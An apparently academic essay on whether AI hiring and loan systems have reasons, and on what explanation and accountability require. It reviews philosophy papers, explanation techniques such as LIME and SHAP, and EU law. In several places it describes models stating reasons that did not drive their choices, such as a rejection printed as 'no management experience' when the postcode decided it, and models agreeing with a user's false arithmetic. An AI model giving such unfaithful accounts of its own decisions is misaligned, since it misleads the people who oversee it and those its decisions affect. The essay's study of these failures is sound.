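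The model also stated its hypothesis before it chose a change, so the hypothesis could have influenced the choice. One could test this by replacing the hypothesis with a different one and seeing whether the model chose a different change. If it still proposed the same change, that would support Chacón Sartori's claim that the basis is missing. If the change followed the hypothesis, the model would satisfy at least the dispositional account of basing, even if the hypothesis was bad.

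His results do show, more narrowly, that a model's explanation of why something works can be fluent and wrong even when its advice is good. Someone who follows the advice successfully therefore shouldn't treat that success as evidence for the explanation. The figures come from only two tasks, which differ in many ways besides how much the model could observe, and he acknowledges that they show what can happen, not how often.

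The other experiments give more mixed evidence of basing, at least on the dispositional account. In Freedman and Toni's mismatched cases, removing the stated reason changed the choice about a third of the time, though some of those changes were probably due to chance. Across all their problems, the stated reason matched the inferred driver more often than not. These results seem to rule out the view that models' stated reasons are never connected with their choices, but they also show that a particular stated reason can't be relied on without a test.

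### What someone wants who asks why

One might object that all these experiments hold models to the wrong standard. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) says that when we ask someone "why did you say that?", we usually want considerations that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than a trace of the mechanism that produced the words. When Helen asks about the applicant, Ruth doesn't describe her neurons, and couldn't. A language model can't list its activations either, but it can produce a justification, which Choi thinks is correct if it fits the facts of the subject.

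Choi is right that nobody should fault a model for failing to describe its own arithmetic. This also explains why a justification can be valuable even if it played no part in the decision. If a model gives the right answer to a sum and then prints a valid proof, a student can check the proof and learn from it. How the model got the answer doesn't matter to her, just as readers of a mathematics journal don't mind if an author guessed a theorem before proving it.

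But Choi's two options, a trace of the mechanism and a justification of the content, leave out what people often want. When Helen asks Ruth why she rejected the applicant, she wants to know which consideration led Ruth to do it. Ruth's answer would be about the applicant, not neurons, so it belongs to Choi's level of content. It could give an excellent reason for the rejection and still be false about why Ruth rejected the applicant. If Ruth did so because of the applicant's surname, "she has no management experience" doesn't answer Helen's question.

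The experiments on stated reasons mostly test claims of this kind. Freedman and Toni asked a model whether efficacy or safety had mattered most, then checked the answer by taking efficacy or safety away. They never asked it to describe its activations, and a model can fail their test without being asked to. Looking at the mechanism, for example with the Jacobian lens, is sometimes a good way to check the answer, but the question wasn't about the mechanism.

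The kind of answer needed depends on who is asking. An engineer deciding whether to build a bridge to a model's design needs a sound argument that the bridge will stand. Once she has checked the argument, it hardly matters where the design came from. The applicant, however, is deciding whether to send in the second page of her CV, so she needs to know whether the verdict would change if the model knew about her three years as head of a department. She can't learn that from a sound justification.

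## What accountability requires when a system's reasons are in doubt

Suppose the applicant writes to the third firm, where a recruiter called Martin read the model's verdict and signed the rejection. She might want someone to justify the decision to her. She might suspect that the model marked her down for her postcode, which covers a mostly immigrant neighbourhood, and want someone to take the blame. Or she might only want to know what the decision depended on, so she can decide whether to send the second page of her CV. People call all three accountability, but they differ in what reasons they require.

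### Answering, taking the blame and explaining

Someone is *answerable* for a decision if others can properly demand that she justify it. Ruth is answerable for hers. She can say that the job needs management experience, and she has to reconsider when the applicant shows her the second page. Owen is a harder case, and he counts as answerable under only one of the two definitions that Baum and colleagues mention. David Shoemaker thinks an answerable person must be able to cite her reasons, which Owen can't do. Antony Duff requires, roughly, only that someone can appropriately ask her for an explanation. It is surely appropriate to ask Owen why he rejected someone, so Duff's definition seems better here, since it allows that people can owe an answer they can't give.

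Blame depends more on what moved someone to act than on the reasons he can give. If a foreign-sounding name put Owen off an applicant, the applicant can fairly resent it even though Owen doesn't know that the name was the reason, at least if Owen could have found out by going through his old files. Shoemaker uses "accountability" only for this kind of responsibility, in which someone is a fitting target of anger or gratitude because of the regard he showed for others.

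Liability to pay may require no reasons at all. Some laws make a car's registered keeper pay for the damage it does, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A law could make firms compensate unfairly rejected applicants on the same basis.

An institution can also owe someone an explanation when nobody is to blame. To give one, it has to know what the decision depended on (the explanatory reasons) and usually why it lets decisions depend on that. So the third firm may owe the applicant an explanation even if the model has no reasons. Whether Martin can justify the rejection, or deserves blame for it, depends on what he was in a position to know when he signed.

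### The person who signs

Baum and colleagues argue that a person who makes a decision based on a system's advice is often responsible for that decision only if she has an explanation of the advice. They use "responsible" to mean open to praise or blame.

Baum and colleagues begin by asking why anyone needs to be responsible. One reason is that people take more care when others can blame them, and the other is justice. Suppose a fully automated hiring system ranks April last because she is a Black woman, while a natural disaster harms someone called Berta. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, her situation is morally like Berta's. But people built the system and chose to use it, and it seems April should be able to blame somebody. April's wish for someone to blame doesn't make anyone guilty, so this shows at most that it would be *good* if someone were responsible, which is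 all Baum and colleagues claim.

The people who made or bought the system are often hard to blame. So many of them contributed that it may be unclear who did what. They may have had no way of foreseeing the decision, since the data they would need to test for bias often leaves out traits such as sexual orientation. Even the least biased system possible may treat a few people unfairly, in which case its developers have done nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues therefore want a *human in the loop*, someone who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision herself.

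That isn't enough, because people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. If you turn on a light and, through some freak of the wiring, electrocute your neighbour, you are responsible for turning on the light but not for electrocuting anyone. Herbert, the human resources manager, is in a similar position when he follows the system's advice to reject April:

1. Herbert is directly responsible for discriminating against April only if he is in a position to know that he is doing so.
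2. Whether he discriminates by following the advice depends on what the advice was based on.
3. Without an explanation, he can't know what it was based on.
4. So without an explanation, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

An explanation can help him without mentioning race. If it includes April's university, hobbies and postcode, he may notice that the university is historically Black and that most people in her neighbourhood are Black.

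The argument works only if Herbert is not to blame for trusting the system. Baum and colleagues stipulate that a reputable body has accredited it and that he justifiably believes it is unbiased. But Martin may know that such systems are often biased. If he signs anyway, he is at least responsible for taking the risk, like a driver who doesn't check his mirror. His firm may also be to blame for buying a system that nobody can explain. Otherwise, firms could protect their staff from blame by keeping them ignorant.

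Baum and colleagues' second argument is about disagreement between a person and the system. Herbert goes through the applications himself and puts April in his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would turn Herbert's reasons for hiring her into a reason against. He can't tell which, so he can't weigh the system's reasons against his own, and whatever he does will be arbitrary. The same would be true if he were trying to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable.

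They conclude that human control without explanations faces a dilemma. When Herbert and the system agree, the system is pointless, because he would have made the same decision without it. When they disagree and his own reasons aren't conclusive, the system undermines the responsibility he was supposed to bear.

Agreement is still useful, though. If Herbert and the system tend to make different mistakes, a verdict they share is more likely to be right than either's verdict alone, as with Owen's hunches and his reflection. Herbert can therefore treat agreement as a reason to stop looking and disagreement as a reason to look again. He doesn't have to pick arbitrarily, since he can ring April's referees or ask her how long she expects to stay. Baum and colleagues accept that the system's past record might sometimes settle the matter, but point out that such a record is hard to establish in hiring.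 A firm seldom finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

So something other than an explanation could make Herbert's decision responsible, though an explanation may often be the only practical option, since a recruiter with ninety CVs to read won't ring many referees. But a false explanation could be worse than none. If the model prints "no management experience" when the postcode made the difference, Martin still can't know that he is discriminating, and he has less reason to suspect it. Experiments have found that the reasons models state often aren't what their choices depended on, so someone has to test these reasons before Martin can rely on them.

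Baum and colleagues don't require a human in the loop in every case. A self-driving car may have no time to explain an emergency to its driver, and a bad film recommendation does too little harm to justify involving a person.

### Human control as a response to reasons

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different way to keep people responsible. Their account of *meaningful human control* builds on Fischer and Ravizza's work on reasons-responsiveness and has two conditions. The system's behavior must *track* the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons called for something different. It must also be possible to *trace* that behavior to at least one person who understands what the system can do and her own responsibility for how it behaves.

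These reasons belong to people, so the account doesn't require the system to have any. The third firm wants someone who can run a team of twelve. If the model's verdicts change when a tester adds management experience to a CV, but not when she changes the postcode, they depend on what the firm cares about. If they change with the postcode, the firm has lost control of its hiring, even though Martin signs every letter.

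This account seems right about Martin's signature, which gives him very little control if he always follows the model. It also lets a firm test for control without a general theory of machine minds. But verdicts could track the firm's reasons perfectly even when those reasons are bad. A firm that wanted to keep immigrants out would have excellent control over a model that rejected people by postcode. The account would then help us find the people to blame, though it wouldn't give the applicant a fair decision.

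Baum and colleagues are less optimistic that this approach can secure responsibility for fully autonomous systems, but they regard the two approaches as compatible. Giving explanations to a human in the loop may be one way to achieve meaningful control. They also suggest that Herbert's disagreement with the system threatens his control as well as his knowledge, because he can't act on a reason he can't access.

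### The testimony gap

Martin might tell the applicant that he rejected her because the model said she had no management experience. According to Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, the model didn't tell him anything. They start from Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. Most writers on the subject think that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If both views are true, machines can't make assertions, so their outputs aren't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady call this the *testimony gap*, by analogy with the "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine does harm and nobody is to blame.

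They argue that machines can't be responsible because someone is responsible only if we can make sense of her feeling remorse. We use people's faces and voices to tell remorse from annoyance at being caught, and nothing would count as seeing remorse in something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit this is controversial, since it makes moral agency depend on having the right sort of body. But the argument about testimony depends only on the conclusion that machines can't be responsible, which others reach in different ways.

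Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because someone has nearly always vouched for a machine before we rely on it. A patient who trusts a scanner is really trusting the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator. They also think the gap explains some familiar worries about war. People object to weapons that decide whom to kill, but a machine that merely printed lists of targets would be no better if soldiers routinely attacked them.

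An obvious reply is that an output can be evidence without being testimony. A thermometer's reading is a good reason to put on a coat, even though the thermometer asserts nothing. Brandom allows that we can infer that something red is nearby from the squawk of the parrot in his example, or from the activation of a photocell, because each is reliably correlated with red things. He adds that when a person reports something red, we can also use *what she says* as a premise, whereas with the parrot we can use only the fact that it squawked.

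Sparrow and Flenady accept this about the parrot but still say that unless a human vouches for a machine, its outputs are "evidentially worthless". That is too strong. If someone finds a thermometer on a beach, it may be accurate although nobody vouches for it, and she can check it in melting ice and boiling water. They would say that she then vouches for it herself. But her belief about the weather is reasonable because she checked the thermometer, and she would have had to check a stranger's word too if she had reason to doubt it.

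But the comparison with instruments doesn't help Martin much. A thermometer measures one thing, and you can learn how far to trust it from two or three checks. A language model prints sentences about anything, and its accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. To treat "no management experience" as a reading, Martin would need to know how often the model prints those words about people who have managed someone. In Rastogi's pilot study, about a third of the specific complaints of this kind were false.

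Evidence also needs someone to defend it. Helen can go back to Ruth if she doubts what Ruth tells her, but if the applicant doubts what the model printed, someone at the firm has to answer for it. Sparrow and Flenady draw on McDowell's distinction between an excuse and a justification. If Martin says "the machine said so", he is only offering an excuse. To justify his decision, he would have to say why it is reasonable to rely on the machine about this sort of thing.

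He can do that without understanding how the machine works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed the machine over time and found it reliable. So when the machine's record is good, they ask for less than Baum and colleagues do. But they add that reliability isn't always enough. If police use a program's predictions to justify arrests in a minority neighbourhood that they have long treated badly, people may accept that the program is accurate and still object to how the police use it.

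They also warn against making Martin vouch for outputs he can't check. A firm might require his signature just to have someone to blame. That would make him formally responsible, but it would be unfair to him and of little use to the applicant.

### Whether the system must know what it is doing

So far, the people around the model have borne all the responsibility. In *First‑person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy‑Hiller (2021) ask what would prevent the system itself from bearing some. They find most of the usual conditions for responsibility less of an obstacle than people suppose. Responsible agents must be able to detect and respond to reasons, which Sebastián and Rudy‑Hiller think artificial systems can do. Responsible agents must also be aware of what they are doing, whether it is right or wrong, its consequences and their alternatives.

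This awareness needn't be felt. A driver who gets home while thinking about something else is responsible for how he drove, because information about pedestrians and traffic lights was guiding him and he could easily have called it to mind. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that responsibility requires something close to access consciousness. They also cite a survey in which people thought God had much agency but no experience, and that frogs had experience without agency. The survey is evidence about how people think of minds, not about what responsibility requires, but the case of the driver is convincing.

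They find only one serious obstacle. Marta takes a test that turns her nose a different colour if she has COVID-19. Poor light makes her nose look normal, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she may believe the neighbour and still not be responsible for spreading the disease. She needs to know something she would express by saying, "*I* am going to the cinema with COVID-19." Philosophers call this a *de se* or first-person representation.

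A system could have a complete impersonal description of the world and still not know which thing in it is itself. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an argument from David Lewis in which two robots, R2D2 and C3PO, know every impersonal fact about the room they are in. Both know that R2D2 is beeping and C3PO is talking, but it doesn't follow that either knows which robot it is. Giving a robot a name or a tag doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would also have to know that the name or tag was its own.

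What we should test therefore depends on what first-person representation is. Some philosophers explain it by conscious experience, in which case we don't know how to test for it in a machine. Sebastián has argued elsewhere that it comes from a system maintaining itself, as living things do. If so, we should test whether a machine acts to preserve the conditions it needs to keep going. A few philosophers deny that it is anything special, and if they are right, there is no such obstacle.

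One could begin with a simpler experiment, in which the firm's agent, known there as System 7, receives the message "System 7 is rejecting people whose second page didn't load." The agent will stop and reload the pages if it takes the message to be about itself, but carry on if it takes it to be about another system. If it stops only because its instructions include the sentence "You are System 7", Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would want to know what makes it take "you" to refer to itself. But Marta would also stop because someone told her which Marta the neighbour meant, so it isn't obvious that the agent lacks anything she has.

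The weakest part of their paper is its treatment of right and wrong. They say that a system can represent the moral character of actions if it has a function that assigns "permissible" or "impermissible" to each action in each set of circumstances, but a lookup table could do that. They consider the objection that such a system wouldn't understand *why* an act is wrong, and reply that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation and so might hold a moral one. That shows at most that a model can discuss wrongdoing, not that the discussion would change what it does.

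### Whether the system keeps trying

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test based on what a system does. He thinks a system can be accountable if it has sufficiently strong commitments to the relevant norms, such as moral norms or traffic rules. A commitment is more than a tendency to comply. Someone committed to helping the poor may do too little, but she accepts criticism and tries to do better.

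He claims that *meta-reflection* is both necessary and sufficient for having such a commitment. He looks for it rather than for beliefs inside a model because present methods of finding those beliefs are unreliable. A strategy is *resource-rational* if no other strategy would serve the system's goal better in its environment, given constraints such as its memory, its time or misleading information. A system is capable of meta-reflection if it stays resource-rational when those constraints change, finding another way when the task gets harder and taking advantage when it gets easier.

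Commitments vary in strength. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and has nothing else to eat, and also to avoid offending a host. Another would eat it only if she were starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein says that one commitment is stronger than another if the constraints that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. Starvation would defeat both the first and second vegans' commitments, but good manners would defeat only the first's, so the second is more committed. If one person gives in only to hunger and another only to good manners, neither is more committed.

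To test a recruitment system, we would specify a goal, such as rejecting only people who don't meet the job's requirements, and then interfere with how the system works. We might let it read only half a CV at a time, insert a false note saying that the applicant has never managed anyone, or give it a tool for finding missing pages. A system strongly committed to that goal would read both halves, check the note against the CV and use the tool. A weakly committed one would start rejecting people whose relevant experience was in the second half.

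Fleig-Goldstein thinks language models already have real but limited commitments. If a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. Some image generators, on the other hand, drew an elephant when someone asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another elephant. What matters for accountability is which constraints make a system fail. He distinguishes three kinds of failure:

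- *Excusable*: a driver misses a speed-limit sign because another car is overtaking her dangerously. She did something wrong but isn't to blame.
- *Forgivable*: she misses the sign because she is upset about work. She is to blame, but she remains a competent driver.
- *Competence-undermining*: she misses it because she is drunk, and does the same twice more. She should lose her licence, and others should no longer treat her as a responsible driver.

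Whether we should excuse a failure depends mainly on whether the agent could reasonably be expected to overcome the constraint that caused it. Machines often fail in ways that people don't, as when a model overlooks something because it came in the middle of a long text, so we would have to decide afresh which of their failures to excuse.

We could start testing this proposal tomorrow, which is a great advantage, but it is also very permissive. A stream that flows round a rock stays on course for the valley when conditions change, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that it might have a very weak sort of commitment. He says that accountability requires far stronger commitments, and to norms of the right kind. But the same doubt arises about these, because a program might keep a firm's hiring free of discrimination through every disturbance we could devise and still not treat discrimination as something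 wrong. Fleig-Goldstein claims that observing meta-reflection *entails* that a commitment is present. That is true only if meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment, and the stream and the program give us reason to doubt that it is.

He considers a related objection, that committed agents must be able to own up to their failures, but language models sometimes respond to a serious complaint with "That's an excellent observation". He replies that a system needs meta-reflection to recognise an error as an error. But he concedes that more of it may not be enough to teach a model when to apologise, and the ability to own up is a large part of what the applicant wants from whoever wronged her.

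An agent could pass one of the two tests and fail the other. It might overcome every obstacle to fair hiring without recognising last week's unfair rejection as its own, perhaps because a different instance of the model sent it. Another agent might recognise the rejection as its own and do nothing about it. Being accountable to the applicant seems to take both abilities, because admitting the unfairness means little unless the agent also changes its conduct, and a change of conduct alone doesn't answer her. Even a system with both abilities couldn't pay her compensation, so the firm would still have to be liable.

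### Whether there is a right to an explanation

If the model can't answer to the applicant, she may still have a right to an explanation of its output. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, asks what such a right would be for. An explanation can help people see whether a decision was fair, plan what to do next, and judge whether a system is harming society. These aims call for different explanations. Someone whose bank refuses her a mortgage can plan better if she learns that her short loan history made the difference. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know *why* loan history made a difference. Loan history may indicate how responsibly people borrow, or only how rich they are.

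Taylor thinks this further question often asks for a reason in the sense of the decision-maker's own motivation, and an automated system may have none. Asking it for one is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. Even information about what made a difference to the decision may be impossible to extract from a very complex system. If the right required all this, banks and hospitals would have to disclose far more about automated decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. The case for a right has to be strong enough to justify that burden.

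But the bank can answer the question about loan history without knowing the system's motives. It chose to let the system use loan history, or at least didn't prevent it, and it can say why. It can also test whether loan history predicts repayment among people who are equally rich. Taylor allows that a system may have reasons "by proxy", from the institution that uses it, but objects that institutions usually keep those reasons secret too. That is true, but a law can require institutions to disclose their reasons, even though it can't make an incomprehensible system comprehensible.

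Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever goes on inside it. She compares this with Kate Manne's view of misogyny as something women face rather than something misogynists think. Outcomes are the better evidence of a pattern, since a firm can hardly explain away a thousand rejections that correlate with postcode. But an individual applicant can't learn from those statistics whether to send in her second page.

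In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that there is a general right to an explanation. According to a summary by MINT, a research group they are affiliated with, they hold that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, although explanations sometimes matter. One can accept this and still think the job applicant has a right to one. If a film service recommends the wrong film, she doesn't need an explanation, because she can choose another film. She can't just choose another job, and if the hiring decision was mistaken, she may be able to correct the mistake if she knows what it was.

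### What a post hoc explanation provides

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use the distinction between motivating and normative reasons to criticise the usual techniques for explaining opaque systems. They say a proper explanation should provide a motivating reason. Techniques such as LIME are supposed to provide one but provide at most a normative reason.

Suppose a bank uses a complex model to decide on loans and refuses Steve. LIME builds a simpler model to approximate the complex one, adding or subtracting a fixed amount for income, debts and so on, and it gives the same result for him. The bank then tells Steve that he would have got the loan with a higher income. But the simple model fits only cases like his, just as a straight line matches a curve only near the point where it touches. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different simple model and a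 different explanation. Babic and colleagues call this kind of explanation a rationalisation.

Another technique, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the features of the case. It borrows a method for sharing costs fairly. Suppose Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice orders it, it costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob orders it, it costs 15 dollars, because his passenger rating is worse, and adding Alice costs 5. Each pays the average of what he or she adds:

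Alice: (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.50 dollars  
Bob: (10 + 15) ÷ 2 = 12.50 dollars

SHAP does much the same with features such as income and debts instead of passengers. As Babic and colleagues say, the result is one way the features could add up to the output, not a description of how the model produced it.

They are right that neither technique reveals a motivating reason, and if Graff is right that these models take nothing to count in favour of anything, there is none to reveal. But it seems wrong to call the techniques' outputs normative reasons. If LIME shows that Steve's postcode lowered his score, that doesn't *favour* refusing him. When LIME works, it gives an explanatory reason, something that made a difference to the output in cases like his. That is what we need to know if we suspect the difference was unfair.

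Babic and colleagues conclude that we should ask for *justifiability* instead. A system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for the way its use distributes benefits and harms. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown that it is effective. An appeal judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually led her to the decision. Understanding a system perfectly can also reduce people's trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car.

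The sports car example shows that understanding a system doesn't always make us trust it. But it also shows why we want to understand it, since we could hardly object to the rule about cars if we didn't know about it. Even if the third firm's system is justified as a whole, for example because it rejects fewer suitable people than recruiters do, it may still have rejected this applicant by mistake.

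### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws bear on the applicant's case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The AI Act dates from 2024 and is taking effect in stages.

| Provision | When it applies | What she can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | An automated process alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where the exception is for a contract or consent, she can have a person intervene, put her side and contest the decision |
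| GDPR, Article 15 | At least in the cases that Article 22 covers | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and likely consequences for her |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly serious effects, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |

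For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 15 of the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice largely settled this on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, since she couldn't be expected to understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs her interests against the company's.

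Martin's role matters under the GDPR because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. So the third firm probably can't avoid the rule by having Martin sign whatever the model recommends. If he weighs the advice himself, the applicant may lose her rights under Article 22, even though there is then a person who could answer her.

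Article 86 of the AI Act would help her then, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, and systems that filter job applications are on the high-risk list. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right. Its starting date has become less clear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to 2 August 2028. The December date applies to recruitment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. The applicant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

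None of these provisions requires the system to have reasons of its own. Article 15, as the Court interprets it, covers procedure and explanatory reasons, meaning what made a difference. Article 86 comes closer to requiring the institution's reasons, because the firm has to explain the main elements of *its* decision, which would naturally include the grounds. But a firm could perhaps comply by saying that the model scored applicants for management experience and that Martin rejected everyone below a certain score, without saying why it thought the score was a good guide.

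The firm can't safely comply by forwarding the words "no management experience". If the applicant's postcode produced the decision, those words don't describe the principles actually applied. The firm would do better to run her CV again with the missing page and tell her whether the result changes.
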